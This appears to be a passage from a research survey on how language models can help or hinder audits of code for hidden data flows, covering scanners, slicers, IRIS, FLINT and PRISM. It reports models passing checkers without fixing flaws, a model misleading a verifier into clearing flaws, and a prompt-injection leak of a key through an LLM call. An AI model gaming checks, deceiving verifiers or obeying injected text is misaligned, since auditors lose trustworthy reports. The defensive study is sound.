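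The RiskyPy judgements are also uncertain. Two experts labelled 50 of the programs and agreed on only 33, and the judge model matched them on 28 of those 33.

Semgrep and Bandit mainly match patterns in code, so these figures do not show how often slicing or full taint analysis would miss flaws. Lunghi and colleagues left out CodeQL because they needed a scanner fast enough to run after every line, and they acknowledge that better data-flow analysis could change the results. Conventional analysers also miss many flaws in human-written code.

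There is less evidence about CodeQL. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) used it on Python code from seven older AI tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3. CodeQL caught a simpler version of the file-path flaw in `handle`, in a function by Gemini that opened an image using a name from the web request without checking the name. It raised no alert on a version by Watsonx, IBM's model, that used a library function to keep the file inside a fixed directory. The request influences which file opens in both versions, but the library function acts as a sanitiser.

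CodeQL found no examples of six of the study's twelve weakness types, and its queries did not cover three of those six. Morkonda and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for the six types instead, so there is no independent check on GPT-4o's findings.

A worse result for CodeQL comes from Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, where it detected none of 90 AI-written programs with flaws that a theorem prover had confirmed. Most were integer overflows, like this one in C:

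```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

This line reserves memory for n numbers of four bytes each. Suppose n is 2³⁰ + 1 and the computer stores the total size, 4n bytes, in 32 bits. The correct size is 2³² + 4, but the stored value is 4, so the program gets room for one number instead of more than a billion.

A slicer would correctly report that the amount of memory depends on n, but that is also true of a safe version that first checks the size of n. Finding the flaw requires arithmetic, so this test is a poor measure of how well an analyser traces dependencies. A tool from the company Blain and Noiseux run selected the 90 programs, so it could not have missed any of them.

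### Code written to satisfy the checker

An auditor could send a scanner's alerts back to the model that wrote the code. Lunghi and colleagues tested Steering, a method that runs Semgrep after each line the model writes. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it. It then adds the alert and a suggested fix to the prompt, and the model resumes writing from the point of deletion. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore the suggestion if it conflicts with the task.

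On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share that worked and had no alerts rose much more, from 10.0% to 57.1%. Many of the original alerts were false, so removing them did not make the code safer. In other cases, the model removed the pattern Semgrep had flagged but left the program insecure.

The same gap appeared with other methods of passing on alerts. Lunghi and colleagues compared four methods on three models using RiskyPy. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek. When DeepSeek criticised and revised its own work without a scanner, that share reached 63.5%, almost as high as with Steering, but this used about ten times as many tokens.

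BaxBench shows how an alert can make a program worse. Its instructions require each server to accept connections from other machines, but a Semgrep rule warns against the setting that allows this. In 79 of 83 cases where the rule interrupted a model and the original program worked, the model removed the setting, so other machines could no longer reach the server.

This made the programs look safer, because the attacks couldn't connect either. With DeepSeek, the attacks broke into 22.2% of applications, down from 32.1%, but the share of applications that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%.

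Reports of dependencies could have similar effects. If a report showed that the request in `handle` influences which file opens, a model could remove the dependency by always opening the same file, which would make the function useless. If a taint analyser reported that a program wrote the whole key to the log, the model could replace that line with a series of tests on the key, each logging a different constant. The log could still reveal the key, but the analyser would no longer report the leak.

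Lunghi and colleagues did not test for either of these changes, but their results suggest that a clean report is weaker evidence that the code has no problems once a model has revised it to satisfy the same checker. The revision removes the problems the checker detects and may leave others.

### Clean programs that fail when run

Running a program can reveal flaws that a static scanner misses. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) started with 1,355 Python programs from three security collections. The static scanners Bandit and Semgrep found nothing wrong with 654 of them. GPT-5.4 nano then read these 654 and suggested 394 possible flaws in 235 programs. The same model wrote and ran attacks to test each suggestion, and a flaw counted as confirmed only if at least three of five attempts succeeded.

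The attacks confirmed flaws in 83 programs, or 12.7% of those that had passed the scanners. With partial successes, the total is 95 programs, or 14.5%. The model tested only flaws it had already identified as possible, so the true number of exploitable programs could be higher.

But the programs are not typical of what a coding assistant writes. RedCode, a collection that tests coding agents for risky behaviour, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws. Only 12 came from CyberNative, a collection of code that models had generated to be vulnerable. The same model suggested and tested every flaw, so the same error could affect both steps. For example, it "confirmed" all 29 suspected cases of weak random numbers, perhaps because it only had to show that the program used an ordinary random-number generator.

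Many of the 120 confirmed flaws would not appear in an information-flow audit, including 38 that involve weak random numbers or weak password hashing. But another 13 involved untrusted control of a file name or path, the kind of dependency that a slicer would report in `handle`. Pourleyli and colleagues did not run a slicer or CodeQL, so the study does not show how many of the 120 flaws a tool that traces dependencies would have missed.

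### When a model reviews its own code

If a model writes a flaw because it doesn't recognise the danger, it may miss the flaw again as a reviewer. Suppose the writer introduces a flaw in 10% of the places where one is possible, and the reviewer would overlook a flaw in 10% of those places. If their errors are independent, 1% of the places end up with an unnoticed flaw. If the errors have correlation ρ, the share is

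0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

This gives 5.5% for a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if the writer and the reviewer always fail in the same places.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are likely to fail together when one writes code and the other reviews it, because they share training data and design, but it does not measure this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more similar when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Its evidence comes largely from multiple-choice questions, so the correlation could be quite different for missed data flows.

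Researchers studying code have more often tested whether models judge their own work too generously. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote software fixes and then rated how likely the fixes were to be correct. When they did the rating in a new conversation, they rated a working fix higher than a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they rated the fix in the same response in which they wrote it, and to 92% when they rated it in their next turn.

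Telling the model that it had written the fix made little difference if it rated the fix in a new conversation. Auditors can therefore avoid most of this bias by running the review in a new conversation, though this does not give the reviewer any knowledge that the writer lacked.

A model can explain the relevant rule correctly and still fail to apply it. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested models that converted programs from Python 2 to Python 3, where some operations give different results. For example, 7 / 2 is 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. When the models reviewed their own conversions, they caught about 68% of the unintended changes in behaviour. Several explained the difference between the two versions correctly, then concluded that the program would behave as before.

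One model approved all of its own errors, while the model that made the most errors caught all of them. So a model that often makes a certain kind of mistake is not necessarily bad at catching it.

Blain and Noiseux also had five models review their own flawed programs. The models caught 70 of 89 flaws, with detection rates from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. This is far better than CodeQL did on almost the same programs. But the test included no safe programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have had a perfect score. The models also didn't review each other's code, so the result doesn't show whether they were worse at finding their own flaws than those of other models.

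### Adding a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers from different developers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each of which contained five planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a new conversation, together found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

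GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a less capable model from a different developer, did no better than Claude on its own. A reviewer's ability may therefore matter at least as much as its independence from the writer.

Song's test also leaves out the main way a writer and a reviewer could share a blind spot, because the errors were planted and were not necessarily mistakes that Claude would have made. To test for shared blind spots, researchers would need to collect flaws that models introduced without being asked to, have several models review their own and one another's code, and check whether each did unusually badly on its own code. No study discussed here does this for flows from secrets or untrusted inputs.

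*The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that text in a program's code can also influence a model reviewer. Using a slicer avoids this risk, which exists whether a person or a model wrote the program.

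## Which parts of the audit a model can be given

An audit for hidden dependencies involves several tasks besides tracing. Someone has to:

- name the sources and sinks
- summarise library code that the analyser doesn't examine
- write the queries that tell the analyser what to look for
- trace the dependencies
- judge whether the sanitisers work
- decide which flows the program may have
- dismiss false alarms
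- explain the findings to whoever has to fix them

A language model can attempt all eight parts of the audit, but its mistakes do more damage in some than in others. Auditors will investigate a false alarm, but they won't notice a missed flow unless another step also checks for it.

### Naming sources and sinks

Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, had a model name the sources and sinks and left the tracing to CodeQL. Their system, also called IRIS, searches a Java project for one type of flaw at a time:

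1. CodeQL lists the library functions that the project calls and the parameters of the project's own public functions.
2. The model labels each item as a source, a sink or neither.
3. CodeQL searches for data-flow paths from the sources to the sinks.
4. The model reads the code around each path and dismisses the paths it considers harmless.

IRIS found a flaw in cron-utils, a library that handles schedules for automatic jobs. When someone submits an invalid schedule, the library copies the text into an error message, then passes the message to a function that runs any expression it contains. An attacker can therefore run commands by submitting them as a schedule. CodeQL missed the flaw because its lists lacked the necessary entries, but found it once the model had labelled both ends of the path.

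The researchers tested IRIS on 120 known flaws, each in a different project, with an average of 300,000 lines per project. They also tried mixing GPT-4's labels with CodeQL's own:

| Sources from | Sinks from | Known flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | CodeQL | 27 |
| GPT-4 | CodeQL | 36 |
| CodeQL | GPT-4 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 55 |

The totals of 55 and 27 match the published counts for each type of flaw. The scoring is slightly lenient for both systems, because it counts a flaw as found if any reported path passes through the code that the repair changed.

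The third row shows how many flaws an audit can miss when sources are missing. With the same tracer and sinks, replacing GPT-4's sources with CodeQL's reduced the number of flaws found from 55 to 24. CodeQL gave no error or unfinished trace for the other 31, and a better tracer would not have found them, because a tracer never starts from a value that nobody has marked. If a model identifies 90% of the sources and 90% of the sinks, and its misses are independent, even perfect tracing finds only 81% of the flows.

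A taint analyser can also miss a source that is on its list. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (2026) describes an app that looks up its source method by reflection. The researchers had given FlowDroid, a taint analyser for Android, every source their model-based method found, but FlowDroid could not recognise the call, so it never started tracing.

IRIS still missed 65 of the 120 flaws. Some sources probably never reached the model, because IRIS considers a parameter of one of the project's own functions only if a project test calls that function directly.

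The false-discovery rate, the share of reported paths that are false, averaged 84.8% for IRIS and 90.0% for CodeQL. Both figures are upper limits, because any path outside the repaired code counts as false, even if it leads to a real but unreported flaw. Li and colleagues examined 50 of IRIS's alarms by hand and judged that 27 exposed something an attacker might use. The other 23 give a false-discovery rate of 46%. They report no such check for CodeQL, so the 46% can't be compared with CodeQL's 90%.

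When a model labels sources and sinks, labeling too much is safer than labeling too little. DeepSeekCoder, a small 7-billion-parameter model, found 52 of the flaws, nearly as many as GPT-4, though with a false-discovery rate of 95.4%. An auditor can have a program list every input and call, then treat each as a source or sink unless someone gives a reason to exclude it. A second model can then review the exclusions, because they are the only labels that can hide a flow.

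Lin (2025), in *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis*, presents AdaTaint, a system meant to check the model's labels symbolically. The method section describes a weaker process than the constraint checks claimed in the abstract. AdaTaint asks the model the same question several times, takes a majority vote, and then uses a trained classifier to filter the warnings. Voting can't recover a source that the model misses every time.

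On two collections of test programs, AdaTaint raised precision from 62.1% to 84.3% and recall from 71.3% to 75.4%, compared with the analyser alone. Without the classifier, precision fell to 68.4% but recall rose to 76.2%, so the classifier seems to discard a few real flaws. I would not rely heavily on the paper's figures, because they don't all agree. For example, the loss of recall when the model's labels are removed is 14% in the text but about 10% in the results, where recall drops from 75.4% to 67.5%.

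### Summarising libraries

A model that writes a library summary can hide a real flow by leaving it out, or cause false alarms by adding flows that don't exist. Leaving out a flow is the more dangerous mistake, and a program can catch it. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write summaries for functions written in Go, then used a separate checker to try to prove each summary sound.

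In their example, a function receives a web request and a logger. It writes the request to the log and returns either nothing or a fixed error message. The model's summary contains one flow, from the request to the log. The checker lists the flows that the summary leaves out and tries to rule out each one:

- **Request to return value, and log to return value.** The function only ever returns constants, so no data can reach the return value.
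- **Log to request.** The checker works out what the functions called inside would have to do to create this flow, then confirms that they don't do it.

The return value does reveal something about the request, since the function returns the error message only when the request is empty. But that is an implicit flow, and the checker covers only explicit ones. A summary can therefore pass the checker and still omit a leak like the one from `key` to the log in `handle`.

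The checker proved the summaries sound for 93% of 2,535 methods in six programs. For another 2%, it found no missing flow, but the code used features such as reflection that it can't fully analyse. It could not prove the remaining 5% sound. The 93% is less impressive than it sounds, because for more than 2,000 of the methods the model wrote the broadest possible summary, in which every input affects every output. Such a summary is automatically sound if the program has no unsafe memory operations or data races.

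The summaries were still useful. On three of the six programs, taint analysis timed out after 30 minutes without them. With them, checking and analysis together took at most three and a half minutes, and the summaries added no false alarms. The auditor has to repeat the check whenever the program changes, but the model usually needs to write the summaries only once. If no such checker exists, the broadest summary is the safe choice.

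### When the program calls a language model

A program that calls a language model fills in the blanks of a prompt, sends it to the model and uses the answer. The call acts as a function whose code nobody can usefully read. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes PRISM, a system that summarises such calls by trying to determine which blanks influence the answer.

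Three models compare the text in each blank with an answer and choose from 25 labels, such as "Fragment Copy" and "Ignored". PRISM keeps the labels that at least two of the models choose. Four of the labels mean the text did not reach the answer. If a blank has only these labels, a slicer can drop the code that fills it.

Across all 295 files, PRISM made slices 1.1% smaller. The paper's headline figure of 23% is the average for the 14 files in which PRISM removed anything. In a separate test with 110 real flows, PRISM found 93.6% when GPT-5.5 traced the rest of the code, and 72.5% of the flows it reported were real. Assuming that every blank influences the answer finds all 110, but only 31.2% of the reported flows are real.

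Xu and colleagues describe PRISM as sound relative to its labels, but the labels themselves are unchecked. A wrong "Ignored" label therefore hides a flow, and a label based on one typical run is weak evidence about the runs an attacker might choose. If `handle` asked a language model to pick the log tag, using a prompt that contained both the name and the key, the answer might never include the key for ordinary names. But someone could send a name containing an instruction to repeat the whole prompt, and the key would end up in the log. An auditor looking for leaked secrets should assume that every blank influences the answer, and use PRISM's labels only to decide which warnings to read first.

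### Writing queries

IRIS uses fixed query templates, which limits the types of flaw it can look for, as *QLCoder* (2025) points out. *QLPro* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has the model write the CodeQL queries as well. The model labels sources and sinks, voting three times on each, then pairs sources with sinks that could form a flaw. It writes a query for each pair, and if the query doesn't compile, a second copy of the model suggests repairs.

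With Claude 3.7, QLPro found 41 of 62 known flaws in ten Java projects, while CodeQL's standard queries found 24. Repairing failed queries raised the share that compiled from 70% to 90.9%. QLPro stops trying to repair a query after a fixed number of attempts, so it never searched about 175 of its 1,924 pairs. These failures are at least visible, and a person could finish the work.

A query that compiles but searches for the wrong thing is harder to notice. If a query for `handle` listed `split` as a sanitiser, it would compile, run and report nothing. *Less Is More* (2026) cites a result for QLCoder, another system in which a model writes complete queries. All of its queries compiled, but only 53.4% succeeded. Letting the model compile and run queries without limit also made the results worse, because it did so too often.

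Auditors can test a query on small programs with known answers. A query for unsafe file paths should report `handle` but not a version that always opens "/srv/index". This test catches the bad `split` entry, but a query that passes can still miss flows unlike those in the test programs.

QLPro's matching step seems to me an unnecessary risk. If the model fails to match a source with a sink, that pair never gets a query, whereas a tracer can search from all sources to all sinks.

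### Tracing and filling gaps

Even the best model in CORE missed 5% of the information flows in functions of at most 100 lines, while a slicer misses none when its assumptions hold. An auditor should therefore use a slicer wherever one works. A model is more useful where the slicer cannot follow a dependency.

*Argus* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to look up known flaws in a project's libraries and derive a list of sinks from them. CodeQL then searches for a path from a source to each sink. If it finds none, perhaps because of reflection or threads, Argus traces the calls back from the sink and has CodeQL search for a path from a source to the topmost caller. Argus joins the two parts, and another agent reviews every step of the combined path before people read the report.

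Argus found 23 flaws in seven large Java projects, compared with one for IRIS and none for CodeQL. The comparison disadvantages IRIS, which must be told in advance what type of flaw to look for. Argus examined only 66 sinks, while IRIS labelled 33,381. A short list makes careful review practical, but Argus will not report a flow to any sink missing from the list. Nobody had a complete list of the flaws in these projects, so the share that Argus missed is unknown.

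A path that the reviewing agent wrongly rejects is also lost unless a person reads the rejections. It is safer to let the model add links to the dependence graph but never remove any, because a wrong link can cause a false alarm but can't hide a flow.

### Judging sanitisers and other checks

When a model judges a sanitiser, the dangerous mistake is to accept one that doesn't work. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, found an example in a business-intelligence program that lets users delete their access tokens. The program uses a permission library to check whether the caller may delete a token that belongs to a certain user. But the programmer entered the caller's own identity as the owner, so the check always passes, and anyone who learns the identifier of another user's token can delete it. The model they used found no flaw in this code when they asked it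 directly.

The FLINT system looks for missing or faulty access checks in web applications. The model lists the places where a request reaches stored data and cites the checks meant to protect them. A conventional program then traces where the values in each check came from and tests whether the check comes before the data access on every path. FLINT treats an access as safe only if this program confirms the check. In the token example, none of the values in the check came from the stored token, so FLINT rejected it.

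The researchers compared several methods on 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, all using the same model. These are averages across projects:

| Method | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the same code as FLINT | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% |
| Claude Code, with the whole project | 91.9% | 12.3% |
| Codex, with the whole project | 97.1% | 22.9% |

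The coding agents did better than FLINT on both measures, so adding a verifier doesn't necessarily make a system more accurate. It does make the system more resistant to bad arguments. Yang and colleagues gave FLINT 2,926 false claims that a check protected the data, and none led it to clear an access known to be unprotected. In an early test, though, a model that tried to mislead the verifier got it to clear three of 34 known flaws, and the team added a rule for each gap they found.

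FLINT can't assess an access that the model never lists. It missed five of 43 known flaws of this kind, two of them because the model hadn't listed the access. IRIS had the same weakness, since its tracer had nothing to follow when a source was missing.

FLINT does not check sanitisers for file paths or web pages, but an auditor can apply the same rule to them. Each flow stays on the list until a test or proof has confirmed that its sanitiser works for that sink.

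### Deciding which flows are allowed

Some flows are part of a program's job. A password check is the simplest case:

```
def login(guess, stored):
    return guess == stored
```

A slicer correctly reports that the result depends on the stored password. For the guess "tiger", the result is true if the stored password is "tiger" and false if it is "lemon". The function therefore violates noninterference, as any password check must, but each result reveals at most one bit of information about the password.

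If the function instead returned the number of correct characters at the start of the guess, the slicer would report the same dependency, but the function would be far more dangerous. If passwords are eight random letters and digits, an attacker who learns only whether a guess is right may need up to 62⁸ guesses, or about 218 trillion. An attacker who learns how many characters are correct can work out one position at a time and needs at most 8 × 62 = 496 guesses.

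The slicer can't distinguish an allowed flow from a forbidden one until someone writes down what the program may reveal. Let R(g, s) be the result for guess g and stored password s. If the program may reveal only whether the guess is right, then

R(g, s₁) = R(g, s₂) for every guess g and every pair of passwords s₁ and s₂ that both differ from g.

The original function satisfies this rule because every wrong guess returns false. The counting version breaks it, since "tiger" scores 1 against "table" and 0 against "lemon". The rule does not limit how many guesses someone may make, so that needs a separate decision.

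A model can draft such a rule from a program's documentation and variable names, and may well guess correctly what the programmer intended. But if the rule allows too much, every later step will miss a flow, because each tool will correctly report that the program obeys the rule. Since no tool can find this mistake, the person responsible for the secret has to read the rule and approve it.

### Dismissing warnings and explaining findings

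Wrongly dismissing a warning hides a real flaw. In Li and colleagues' test on Android drivers, BugLens, which lets a model dismiss warnings, lost real bugs, while EVIDENT, which leaves that decision to a conventional analyser, lost none. Where no analyser can decide, a model can still sort the warnings so that people first read those most likely to be real. In the IRIS test, using this kind of judgement to filter warnings improved the results for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 3 model but made them worse for the smaller models.

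Explaining a finding is the safest task to give a model, because the finding stays on the list even if the explanation is wrong. The main danger is that a developer fixes the wrong thing. Anyone can check the explanation by comparing it with the trace, or by running the program on two inputs that the model predicts will give different results.

### Proofs that a program can check

A model can also support a claim of "no dependency" by writing a formal proof, which a program called a proof checker then verifies step by step. The checker rejects the proof if the model makes a mistake, so the model doesn't need to be reliable. Writing such proofs by hand takes too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

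A proof helps an audit only if it covers the property being audited. If a model proved that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, that wouldn't show whether a secret can reach a log. A proof for an information-flow audit would have to compare two runs. To show that the key in `handle` doesn't influence the file path, the model would have to prove the earlier equation F(r, k₁) = F(r, k₂) for all requests and keys.

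A person still has to read the theorem, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. For example, a model could prove that the log entry is the same for every pair of keys that begin with "A", which is true of `handle` but misses the leak. The theorem is one line, though, so it is much easier to read than the proof, and it stays the same if the model has to rewrite the proof.

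### A division of the work

This table sets out who should decide each question, assuming that the model may make suggestions for all of them:

| Task | Mistake that hides a flow | Mistake that causes a false alarm | What can check it | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name sources and sinks | Leaving one out | Labelling a harmless value | A full list of inputs and calls; a second model | The auditor |
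| Summarise libraries | Omitting a flow | Adding a flow | A soundness checker, for explicit flows | The checker, or the broadest summary |
| Write queries | Searching for the wrong thing | Searching too widely | Small programs with known answers | The auditor, after tests |
| Trace dependencies | Missing a link | Inventing a link | A slicer; for reported flows, the trace | The slicer |
| Judge sanitisers | Accepting one that fails | Rejecting one that works | Attack tests; a proof | The proof, or the auditor after tests |
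| Decide which flows are allowed | Allowing too much | Forbidding a necessary flow | No tool | The owner of the secret or file |
| Dismiss warnings | Dismissing a real flow | Keeping a false one | A sound analyser; a proof checker | The analyser or checker |
| Explain findings | None directly, but the repair may be wrong | None | The trace; a pair of runs | The model |

### Auditing `handle`

A program can list the possible sources and sinks in `handle` without a model's help. The function has two parameters, `req` and `key`, and calls `split`, `startswith`, `log` and `open`. A model would probably label `key` as a secret because of its name, but might not if the programmer had called the parameter `colour`. With only two parameters, the auditor can avoid this risk by treating both as sources. The model labels `log` and `open` as sinks, and the auditor agrees.

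For the library functions `split` and `startswith`, the broadest summary is accurate because each function's result depends on everything it receives. If `log` could fail on some tags, however, the key would influence whether the file opens. The model can flag this possibility, and the auditor checks it by reading the code of `log`. We assume here that it never fails.

The slicer then traces the flows. It has to follow conditions as well as assignments, since a taint query would find only the flow from the request to the file path. Xie and colleagues found no practical tool for this in Python, but the dependence graph of a 12-line function is small enough for a short program to build and a person to check. For each flow that the slicer reports, the model suggests a pair of runs that should give different results, and the auditor runs them:

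| Flow | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Request to log | An empty name produces no entry; "a/b" produces one | Allowed |
| Request to `open` | "a/b" opens /srv/a; "c/b" opens /srv/c | Allowed for public files only |
| Key to log | "A7f2" logs "staff"; "K7f2" logs "guest" | The key's owner decides |
| Key to `open` | The slicer finds no dependency | None needed, if `key` is an ordinary string |

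The model might label the request safe because of `split`. The auditor can refute this by running the function with the name "backup.sql/x", which still opens a private file.

If the key's owner decides that the log must reveal nothing about the key, the model can write this repair:

```
1   def handle(req, key):
2       name = req["name"]
3       if not name: return None
4       prev = ""
5       for part in name.split("/"):
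6           path = "/srv/" + prev
7           prev = part
8       log("request")
9       if path not in PUBLIC_FILES: return None
10      return open(path)
```

The auditor runs the slicer again. It finds no flow from `key` to either sink, because the function no longer uses the key. It still correctly reports that the request influences `open`. The auditor confirms that "backup.sql/x" now returns nothing, that a request for a public file still works, and that every file in `PUBLIC_FILES` really is public. The slicer can't check whether the files are public, and the model's answer would only be a guess based on their names.

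The repaired function still drops the last piece of every name. Asking a model to explain the function might well reveal this bug, which no slicer would report.
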